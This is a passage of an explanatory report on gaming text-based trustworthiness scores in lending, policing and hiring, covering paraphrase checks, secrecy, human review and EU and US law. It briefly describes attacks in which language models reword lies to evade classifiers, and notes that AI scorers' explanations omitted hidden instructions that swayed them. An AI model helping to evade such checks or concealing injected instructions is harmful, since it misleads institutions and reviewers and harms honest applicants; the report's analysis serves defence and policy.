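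The AUC of 0.980 looks too high, because manipulation should not make loans easier to judge than before. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the numbers by a fixed amount, and the retrained model learns to recognise the shift. The ordinary model approved 84.0% of good loans both with and without this attack, which suggests that the researchers altered only the loans that ended in default. The retrained model could then treat signs of alteration as signs of default. That would work less well in practice, because applicants who repay their loans also round up their incomes.

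The researchers recommend combining adversarial training with plausibility checks, consistency rules and outside verification. A lender can ask for a payslip and check whether the stated income fits the stated ratio of debt to income. But the limits need to make sense in dollars. Incomes in the raw data went up to $8.7 million, so if the researchers' filters left the highest ones in, a change of 0.1 would mean about $870,000. A clerk would notice a change that large at once, but nobody can judge in the same way how often an honest person would write "recent".

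### Scoring several rewordings

An institution can still measure how much a score depends on wording. In a paraphrase-consistency check, it rewords each text several times without changing the facts, scores every version, and reports the range alongside the original score. If the verdict changes between versions, it investigates the case more fully.

In this invented example, a higher score again means that a statement is more likely to be false, and the threshold is 0.50.

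| Version | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Rewording 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Rewording 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Rewording 3 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Rewording 4 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Range | 0.38–0.57 | 0.11–0.17 |
| At or above the threshold | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The original version of statement A would have passed, and so would the average of its five scores, 0.476. But two of the five versions crossed the threshold, so the model's verdict depends on phrasing. Someone should therefore look into the facts, and the disagreement between scores should not be treated as evidence against the writer.

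Someone has to check that the rewordings keep every name, time and amount. If the scorer is a language model, the institution should also score the original several times, since some of the spread in scores may be ordinary variation between runs.

The check should work best against small edits, because search programs often leave the text close to the threshold, where another rewording can push it back across. It is likely to do worse against full rewrites. Rewording with a model like Llama favours liars, since Llama's paraphrases made lies look more truthful and hardly changed the scores of truths. If a lie scores 0.85 and its rewordings score about 0.45, the rule above sends it to investigation, but a rule that used the average or lowest score might clear it.

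A liar who has already used a chatbot may keep a low score when the text is rewritten again, because a second rewrite often changes little, as Cohen and colleagues found with résumés. These predictions come from related experiments, so an institution would need to test the check on its own texts. Training the model for consistency is not a substitute for the check, since Tamber and colleagues found that training on paraphrases barely reduced the success of attacks.

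### Why a stable score can still be wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a text. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) uses a parole decision to show where errors can enter. The prisoner's records may be wrong, and the model may misjudge the chance of another arrest. The parole board wants to know whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime, and an arrest is only a stand-in for that.

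The same applies to a police report. The officer may have summarised the complaint badly, the model may misjudge how an expert would have labelled it, and the expert's label may not match what happened. Rewording the report tests only whether the model's estimate depends on the phrasing. If a victim never saw the robber's face, that detail will be missing from all five versions, and all five might score 0.70. Statement B could be a fluent lie even though its scores are consistently low.

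### Relying on facts that are costly to fake

Another defence is to give wording less weight and rely on evidence that is hard to fake. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an employee who says, "I'll work very hard if you promote me". The employer learns nothing from this, because a lazy colleague could say it too. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A loan applicant's "I have always been dependable" is also cheap talk, and a bank's record of repaid loans is much better evidence.

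Better evidence can also make it useful to disclose the criteria. In another of their examples, a software company screens applicants by the computer magazines they subscribe to, but anyone can take out the same subscriptions. If the company switches to grades in software engineering and confirms them with the college, it can safely announce the new criterion, since the obvious response is to study harder.

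Verifiable details can play the same role in a statement if somebody checks them. A liar takes a risk by inventing a named witness or a card payment if the police will follow it up. But if a model merely counts such details, a chatbot can invent them as easily as any others.

The harm falls on honest people who have no records. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a World Bank figure of more than 1.4 billion adults without access to formal financial services, and a Federal Reserve figure of roughly 11% of US adults whose credit record is missing or too thin to score. This disproportionately affects Black and Hispanic communities. A written explanation may be the best evidence these people can offer, and a robbery victim who was alone may have nothing else.

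An institution can reduce this harm by accepting other evidence, such as utility payments, and by treating a missing record as unknown instead of bad. It can also send someone to check in person, as the Chinese lenders did with farmers, though that takes staff time.

Gathering more data reduces applicants' privacy. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes lenders and insurers that use phone location data and fitness tracker readings. Customers can game this data too, for example by leaving their phone at home when they go to a casino. Relying on things that are hard to change, such as where someone lives, makes gaming harder, but it also makes it harder for people to earn a better score.

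### The case for keeping the model secret

Institutions often respond to gaming by hiding how the model works. The US tax authority, for instance, keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit and the score it gives each taxpayer. Bambauer and Zarsky list secrecy as a countermove, along with adding random variation, changing the model often and making it harder to test the system with repeated queries.

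The lie-detection experiments give this argument some support, since GPT-4o defeated a simple classifier only when it was given the story's score and ten influential words.

Cofone and Strandburg think that institutions overuse the argument. In their view, disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The model relies on evidence that is only loosely connected to what the institution wants to know.
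- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost.
- The change improves the score without making the person more deserving.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that these conditions seldom hold together, but a trustworthiness score based on text can easily meet all four: wording is a weak proxy, anyone can change it, a chatbot lets them do so with almost no effort, and better wording does not make a claim truer. They also argued that complex models are hard to game because people would have to coordinate many changes at once. That was reasonable in 2019, but a chatbot can now rewrite every sentence in seconds.

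Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to disclose a model's features but not their weights also works better for numerical data than for text. Canadian banks are open about how they assess mortgage risk, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming there because income and assets are hard to fake. With text, knowing a short list of influential words was enough to defeat a classifier, even without knowing their weights.

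### The case against secrecy

Secrecy doesn't stop attacks that work without knowledge of the model. When Llama rewrote lies using only feedback from a classifier, most got past it, and a single plain paraphrase was enough for more than a third. An institution can withhold scores and limit attempts, which makes it harder to search for a version that passes, but it cannot prevent an applicant from paraphrasing a text before submitting it. An insider may also leak which words influence the score.

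Secrecy can also favour experienced cheats over honest people. Bambauer and Zarsky describe guidelines that told US police to look for drivers with a single key on the ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener, as possible signs of drug smuggling. Smuggling rings can learn from their drivers' stops and adjust, while an innocent driver does not know that an air freshener looks suspicious. Similarly, a fraud ring that files many claims can learn what passes, but a genuine victim usually files only one.

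The biggest drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot test the model or challenge its results. Cofone and Strandburg point out that institutions have a reason to exaggerate the risk of gaming, because secrecy can also hide bias or poor design. A model that relies on weak evidence is easy to game, so its owner can use that risk as an excuse to hide how weak the evidence is. Cofone and Strandburg suggest improving the evidence rather than keeping the model secret.

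Institutions can disclose some information about a model and keep the rest secret. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) argues that they should provide key information about the training data as well as the variables and weights. For a text-based score, some of the most useful information for outsiders would do little to help someone game it.

| Information disclosed | Help to someone gaming the score | Use to outsiders |
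|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts and who assigned the labels | Very little | Judging whether it measures the right thing |
| Error rates, including for separate groups | Very little | Finding out whom it wrongly flags |
| The training texts themselves | Considerable, because an attacker can train a substitute model | Checking for bias and poor labels |
| The most influential words | Considerable | Spotting features that make no sense |
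| The score after every attempt | Considerable | Challenging a particular result |

An institution could therefore publish the information in the first two rows and let independent testers examine the rest in confidence. It may have to tell applicants more if the law gives them a right to an explanation. Nearly the opposite happened with VeriPol, whose developers published every word's weight while the ministry withheld the usage figures.

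## Whether a human reviewer corrects a manipulated score

Reviewers can correct a wrong score only in the cases they see, and which cases they see depends on how the institution uses the score. This limits how far an institution that cannot make its score hard to game can rely on staff to notice errors. The EU's AI Act also relies partly on human oversight, since it requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

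### Which cases reach a reviewer

| Use of the score | What a reviewer sees | Liar with a good score | Honest person with a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-off | Nothing, unless somebody appeals | Passes unseen | Has to appeal |
| Ranking, most suspicious first | The top of the list | Sinks out of sight | A reviewer may clear them |
| Ranking, best applicants first | The top of the list | A reviewer may notice | Sinks out of sight |
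| Flag for investigation | Flagged cases only | Passes unseen | An investigator may clear them |
| One item in a file | Every case, with other evidence | Other evidence may expose them | Other evidence may clear them |

In three of the five rows, no reviewer sees a liar who scores well. When an employer ranks applicants from best to worst, someone does read the manipulated résumé, but not the honest one it pushed off the shortlist.

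When staff review only flagged cases, the quality of their work can't make up for a flag that never appeared:

share of lies caught = share flagged × share of flagged lies that reviewers confirm

The classifier that Pfründer and colleagues attacked flagged 83% of invented stories and 27% of true ones. Suppose an institution ran it on 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, and reviewers who never made a mistake examined only the flagged ones. They would examine 326 statements and catch 83 lies. Llama rewrote lies so that the classifier flagged only 9% of them. If the liars did as well, the reviewers would examine 252 statements, 243 of them true, and catch 9 lies. They would have no reason to examine the other 91 lies. This is close to a worst case, because Llama had up to ten attempts with feedback.

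### How a lie detector changes accusations

Human reviewers make mistakes, and the score itself can influence them. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, measured this influence with a text-based lie detector. They had 986 people write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend, with a possible £2 bonus for a convincing lie. After removing poor answers, they trained a BERT classifier on 1,536 statements. It was right 67% of the time, identifying 81% of the lies but also labelling 47% of the true statements as lies.

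Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read one statement, decided whether it was true and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. The judges knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to four groups of 510. One group had no access to the classifier, and another always saw its prediction. Judges in the third group could buy the prediction for £0.05. Those in the fourth could try to buy it, but anyone who did was told it was unavailable and got their money back.

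The published percentages imply the following counts. Each group judged 255 lies and 255 true statements.

| Group | Accusations | Lies caught | Honest writers accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 98 (19%) | 40 | 58 |
| Prediction unavailable | 118 (23%) | 55 | 63 |
| Prediction always shown | 155 (30%) | 94 | 61 |
| Prediction for sale | 162 (32%) | 83 | 79 |
| Classifier alone | 326 (64%) | 206 | 120 |

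Judges who always saw the prediction caught more than twice as many lies as those without it, and made hardly any more false accusations. They accused half as many honest writers as the classifier alone did, which is a benefit of having a person decide, but they missed 112 more lies.

The judges achieved this mainly by being reluctant to accuse, rather than by telling the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. They made accusations over 131 of the 326 statements that the classifier labeled as lies and 24 of the 184 it labeled as true. Of these 155 accusations, 94 were right, compared with about 89 if the judges had picked the same number of statements at random within each category. An institution could probably protect honest people just as well by raising the threshold for a flag.

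About a third of the judges who could buy the prediction did so, and they trusted it far more than judges who were shown it without asking for it.

| Classifier's prediction | Accused after buying the prediction | Accused after seeing it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| "Lie" | 85% | 40% |
| "Truth" | 6% | 13% |

Judges who asked for the prediction and received it accused 58% of writers, compared with 28% for judges who asked but couldn't get it, so the prediction itself must account for most of the increase in accusations. Some of the increase may arise because suspicious people are keener to buy a lie detector. Among judges who couldn't get the prediction, those who asked for it accused more writers than those who didn't (28% against 21%). Von Schenk and colleagues treat this difference as statistically insignificant (p = 0.07), although it may be real.

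Von Schenk and colleagues note that paying for the prediction may also have made people feel committed to it. Investigators who used VeriPol didn't pay, but they ran it only by choice, so they may have been more like the buyers than like the judges who saw a prediction they hadn't asked for.

The predictions of "truth" matter most for a liar who has gamed the score. Judges without the software accused 19% of writers of lying, but those who bought a prediction of "truth" accused only 6%. A manipulated score might therefore protect a liar better than no score would. The comparison is rough because the 19% covers all the statements, not just those the classifier labelled true. The judges were also members of the public with only a single text to go on, whereas police officers and loan officers can ask questions.

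### When the score comes with reasons

A language model used as a scorer can also produce an explanation of its rating, which a reviewer can check. But the explanation may be as misleading as the rating. When Wanjura and colleagues tested models, the models' comments almost never mentioned hidden instructions.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether people notice a wrong answer when it comes with a persuasive explanation. Their experiment measured trust in an AI's advice, not the use of a trustworthiness score. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by Llama 3.3. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied the explanations' reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

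| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings, correct answers | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Average trust, correct answers | Average trust, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 64.5% | 65.0% | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Own knowledge | 24.6% | 19.9% | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who went by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as correct ones. Those who went by their own knowledge trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones, but their average trust in wrong answers, 4.47, was still above the midpoint of the scale. The benefit of knowledge is uncertain because participants chose their own reasons, and someone who recognises a wrong answer will naturally say that they relied on what they knew.

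The most persuasive explanations usually had a neutral tone, and the top two cited sources or statistics. Trust in wrong answers was about a point higher on hard questions than on easy ones. This is worrying because reviewers of personal statements are often trying to answer a hard question about a stranger. However, Fan and colleagues filtered out the least convincing explanations in advance and did not test answers without explanations. Their results therefore show that a good explanation can hide an error, but not how much explanations raise trust in general.

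### Sceptical reviewers are still influenced

Choosing reviewers who distrust AI may not solve the problem. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports investment experiments with 1,250 people in which AI advice influenced the decisions even of those who disliked AI.

Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, give figures from two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people. In each round of a game with financial rewards, participants chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a human, and then made their final choice. The researchers calculated how far the advice had moved them:

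weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

Someone who first invests 40, is advised to invest 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Participants' average was 0.43 and did not differ between AI and human advice, even though they slightly preferred human advisers.

The preference was weak, averaging about 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. People with strong preferences did follow their preferred adviser more. The figures from Musso and Kappes are therefore good evidence that mild reluctance makes little difference, but they do not rule out an effect from hostility. Attitudes also mattered in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, where people had to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was right half the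 time. Among those who got the guidance from an AI, people with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse.

Following good advice is sensible, so the important question is whether people resist bad advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it recommended that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it recommended the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. A warning that a score may be biased might therefore do little by itself.

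Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they lack the evidence to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that with access to the advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers from 27% to 9%. Seeing the advice had this effect even on people who hadn't asked for it.

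This seems to conflict with the lie-detection experiment, in which most judges ignored a prediction of "lie" that they hadn't asked for. The results may differ because people are more reluctant to call a stranger a liar than to answer a quiz question. If so, reviewers would easily accept a false "trustworthy" verdict, because agreeing with it requires no accusation. Consistent with this, 87% of the judges who automatically saw a prediction of "truth" went along with it.

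Reviewers who reject bad advice may still doubt their decision. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment with 440 people in which conflicting advice labelled as coming from AI was linked to lower confidence, particularly among people who rejected it. A loan officer who rightly overrules a score might then be less willing to defend that decision to a manager.

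### What makes review a real check

In a field experiment with a bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving a human banker the final say over an AI's investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice. This is some evidence that human reviewers don't spoil a good system's output, but keeping good advice intact is easier than repairing advice that somebody has manipulated.

To correct a manipulated score, a reviewer needs information that the writer could not reword, such as repayment records or an employer's confirmation. A reviewer who reads only a chatbot's version of a loan request is judging the same text that produced the wrong score, and readers in the experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues found rewritten lies more believable than true stories.

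Reviewers also need to see some of the cases the model passed. In the example of 1,000 statements, 748 pass after the liars rewrite their texts, and 91 of those are lies. If staff investigated a random tenth of the 748, about 75 cases, they could expect to find nine lies, as many as in all 252 flagged cases. Multiplying the number of lies found by ten would give the institution a rough estimate of how many it was missing. This works only if the investigation can establish the facts, because a reviewer who only judged the wording would miss many of the same lies.

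Reviewers should also record their own judgement before they see the score. The score can still influence them, since participants in the investment game committed to a first choice and still moved 43% of the way towards the advice. But the institution can then find out how often the score changes a reviewer's mind and, once the facts are known, whether the change was for the better.

Incentives also affect how much people rely on an AI. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people relied less on the AI, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. A reviewer who has to clear forty files a day and can only choose "approve" or "reject" has little chance to do the same. Reviewers need the option to answer "not enough evidence" and the time to look for more.

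An institution can test whether reviewers correct wrong scores by slipping in cases with known facts, some scored correctly and some wrongly, and comparing how often reviewers overrule each kind. A high rate of overruling is little evidence by itself that reviewers catch errors. The judges who automatically saw the lie detector's predictions rejected 60% of its accusations, yet their choices were hardly better than random.

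## What the law requires of scores used in decisions about people

The rules for a trustworthiness score depend mainly on the decision it informs. A score that helps decide on a loan comes under different law from one that helps decide on a police complaint, even if the same model calculates both. Some of the rules are decades old, while several of those written with AI in mind don't apply yet. This was the position in December 2026:

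| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| US credit-reporting and equal-credit laws | In force since the 1970s |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), including Article 22 on automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act: ban on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| California's rules on discrimination by hiring software | In force since October 2025 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Adopted, applies from 1 January 2027 |
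| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Adopted, businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Draft, not binding |

### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring. It allows others, which it classes as high-risk, only if the makers and users of the software meet extra duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. The ban on social scoring applies when a system rates people "over a certain period of time" on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads either to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they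 did.

A lender is probably outside the ban if it scores only the text of one loan application and uses the score only for that loan. It would come much closer to being covered if it scored five years of an applicant's social media posts for honesty. The ban also covers characteristics that a system infers or predicts, so the lender could not defend itself by arguing that the score was only an estimate.

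There is little enforcement practice to show what the ban covers. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the ban took effect, none had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

### Which scores count as high-risk

An annex to the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring of individuals, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and "polygraphs or similar tools" for police and border authorities. In May 2026 the European Commission published guidance on how to read the list, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. National authorities will use the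 guidelines as their starting point, although they are not law.

The draft guidelines describe a credit assessment as an evaluation of a person's "ability and willingness" to pay. A model that rates how reliable a borrower sounds fits this description well because it estimates willingness. But the Act makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud, typically a tool that spots forged bank statements. Under the draft, the exception holds even if the lender also uses the output to judge creditworthiness. A lender might argue that the exception covers its text score because the score is meant to detect applicants who are lying. The draft does require fraud detection to be the main purpose, but lying on a loan application is both fraud and a sign of unwillingness to repay. The final guidelines would need to say whether such a score counts as fraud detection or credit assessment.

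The draft's entry on lie detection by the police is oddly narrow. It describes polygraphs as systems that measure bodily responses such as heart rate, and its examples of similar tools examine voices, eyes, brains, faces or "speech cues". A program like VeriPol, which analysed only the written report, may not count as a polygraph-like tool. A neighbouring entry fits better, since it covers software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, for instance by checking whether a witness's statements are consistent with each other and with verified facts. However, this entry applies only during an open criminal investigation or prosecution, so software that scores complaints before an investigation opens might fall under neither entry.

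The European Commission gives the example of a system used at borders that analyses a traveller's "verbal and non-verbal responses" and shows the officer a credibility indicator. A system that scores written asylum statements would more naturally come under a separate entry, for software that helps officials examine applications.

Under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk, so an institution can't avoid the category by having a person make the final decision. The Act does exempt some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. But *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that this exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, including "reliability", so a score that rates a person's trustworthiness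 is very likely to be profiling.

### Who tests, and who checks

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in the annex. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards and other support in place first.

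The provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts its name to it, is responsible for most of the testing. The deployer is the institution that uses the system, and it can also be the provider. For example, a bank that writes its own rubric and uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

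Providers must test a system before they sell it or put it into use, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. For credit, hiring and police systems, they then assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to repeat the tests. National authorities can demand the documentation afterwards. Buyers receive the accuracy and robustness figures in the instructions for use, but the Act doesn't require providers to publish their test reports. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, so older systems may never be covered. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

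### What "appropriate" robustness leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the main duty relevant to gaming. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and, "where appropriate", measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", including adversarial examples. It doesn't set a numerical standard.

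Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that Article 15 of the Act contains two standards. For robustness, which concerns unintended problems such as errors and inconsistencies, a system must be "as resilient as possible". For cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks by "unauthorised third parties", the protection need only be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues think the second standard is slightly lower because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors.

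A reworded application doesn't fall clearly under either. An honest applicant who has a chatbot tidy up her grammar causes an unintended inconsistency, so the stricter standard should apply. If a liar has the same chatbot disguise a false story, that looks like an attack, but the lender invited the liar to submit a text, so the liar may not be "unauthorised". Because the two texts may be very similar in style, a provider can't give them different levels of protection, and in practice it would have to meet the stricter standard for ordinary rewriting.

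The Act also does not specify how to measure resilience. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on normal and altered texts. A model can appear more robust on one measure than on another. For example, the classifier attacked using Llama kept a respectable AUC but missed about nine in ten of the rewritten lies. A provider free to choose its measure could report only the AUC without stating anything false.

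Even with an agreed measure, somebody has to decide how much failure is acceptable. The Act requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and it allows some risk to remain. With SP-Defense at its best, a single word could still reverse a third of correct verdicts. That may have been the state of the art for such a classifier, but an applicant would be unlikely to consider it appropriate. The Act also allows the conclusion that a system that isn't robust enough for a purpose shouldn't be sold for it.

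Technical standards should eventually fill some of these gaps. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them by April 2025, and a provider that follows an approved standard can presume it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Until the standards are ready, each provider has to decide what is "appropriate" and be able to defend that decision to an authority.

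### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

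This left a gap when a credit agency calculates a score and a bank makes the decision. The agency can say that it decided nothing, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the score works. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed much of the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, and SCHUFA wouldn't disclose how it weighted her data. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

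The court didn't say how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet the test. A bank that rejects everyone below 0.60 plainly meets it, while one that reads each file and occasionally looks at the score probably doesn't. Many institutions are somewhere in between, with a reviewer who formally decides but usually follows the score. The experiments on human review suggest that a reviewer's presence alone is poor evidence of how much the score mattered. Records of how often reviewers depart from the score would be better.

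A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the explanation a person is owed. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

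That kind of explanation is useful and fairly safe when a score uses income or repayment records, since a borrower who learns that she needed another €200 a month still has to earn it. When a score uses wording, she can use the explanation to game it, for example by writing a longer text after learning that one would have passed. A score that a lender can't safely explain is poorly suited to decisions that carry a right to an explanation, which is a better conclusion to draw than that the lender should say less.

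The Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. This would make fully automated lending easier to justify, though the right to contest the result would remain.

### US credit law: accuracy, disputes and reasons

In the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the rejection. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

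That requirement is hard to meet for a score based on text. With a model like VeriPol, the most accurate reason might be that the explanation contained the word "day", which is unrelated to anyone's finances. With a language model, the lender could quote the comments the model gave with its rating, but these may leave out what influenced the rating, as the tests with hidden instructions showed. A lender that can't name a real reason has a legal problem even if its score predicts repayment well.

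The other law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, regulates companies that compile reports on people and sell them to lenders, employers and others. These companies must use reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". People can see their files and dispute errors, which the company usually has 30 days to investigate. A lender that rejects someone partly because of such a report must say so and name the company that supplied it.

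An applicant's right to dispute a score depends on who ran the model. If an outside agency scored her, she may be able to dispute the result with the agency. If the lender scored text she wrote in-house, there is usually no consumer report for her to dispute. Factual errors are also easier to establish than errors in a prediction. An agency that lists a default that never happened has made an error, but it is much less clear that a score is "inaccurate" because replacing a word with a synonym would have changed it.

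### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but it never took effect. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, including those on jobs, housing and financial services, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Businesses objected to its scope, cost and uncertainty, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court with the support of the US Justice Department. As Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* explains, the challengers argued in part that a duty to avoid unequal effects on protected groups forces companies to express the state's views.

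Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, and it covers decisions from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Institutions will have to give notice, and people will have rights to an explanation, correction and human review (summarized in Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). But legislators dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, the parts most likely to have made a company look for weaknesses in advance. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

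California has two sets of rules. One is its civil rights regulations, which since October 2025 have made clear that employers can be liable if automated hiring tools discriminate. The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested and how good the test was. That gives employers a reason to test, and perhaps to check whether translated or simply written applications score lower.

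The second set comes from the state's privacy agency. From January 2027, businesses that use software for significant decisions must tell people in advance, explain the logic and outcome on request, and in many cases let them opt out. The rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Many lenders will also fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

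The legal effect of human review differs between these laws. If a loan officer carefully considers a score and then follows it, California's privacy rules and Article 22 may not apply, but Colorado's law may, because the score still influenced the decision. The officer's involvement does not affect whether the system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Because a score can easily influence a reviewer, Colorado's wording fits the evidence better than a test based only on whether a person took part.

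### The lawsuit over AI hiring scores

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI could extend the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) to many hiring scores. Eightfold's software gives each job applicant a "match score" that predicts how well they suit a position. According to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), the score draws on applicants' résumés, public professional information, data from employers and other datasets. A human may never review applicants with low scores. The complaint alleges that applicants can't see or correct the score or the data behind it.

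Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in a California state court in January 2026, and the case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, is now in federal court. They argue that the company's match score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The Act's definition covers information on a person's "character" and "personal characteristics", and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says that Eightfold's labels include "team player" and "introvert". If the argument succeeds, employers will need applicants' written permission to obtain a score, and will have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it.

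Eightfold replies that it sells software that employers use on their own applicants, and that it does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports. In its latest brief, from July 2026, it called the FCRA "a lasting solution — just to a different problem", as quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The case was still open on 1 October, when Mills (2026) described it in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* as a test of whether AI scoring tools trigger the law's duties.

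Much will depend on where the data come from. If the software processes only what the applicant and the employer supplied, it resembles a sophisticated spreadsheet, and Eightfold's argument is strong. But according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, the complaint also alleges that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and uses it to evaluate other people. A company that gathers information in one place for decisions elsewhere is much closer to a credit agency. So even if the applicants win completely, the ruling might not cover an employer that wrote its own rubric and scored only the applications it received.

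### One applicant, two translations

Suppose Leyla applies for a loan and explains in Turkish that she missed two payments when her employer cut her hours. The lender's software translates her explanation, rates its reliability at 0.57 and automatically rejects her because the threshold is 0.60. She pays a professional translator, applies again with the same facts and scores 0.66. Her legal rights would differ greatly between Vienna and Denver.

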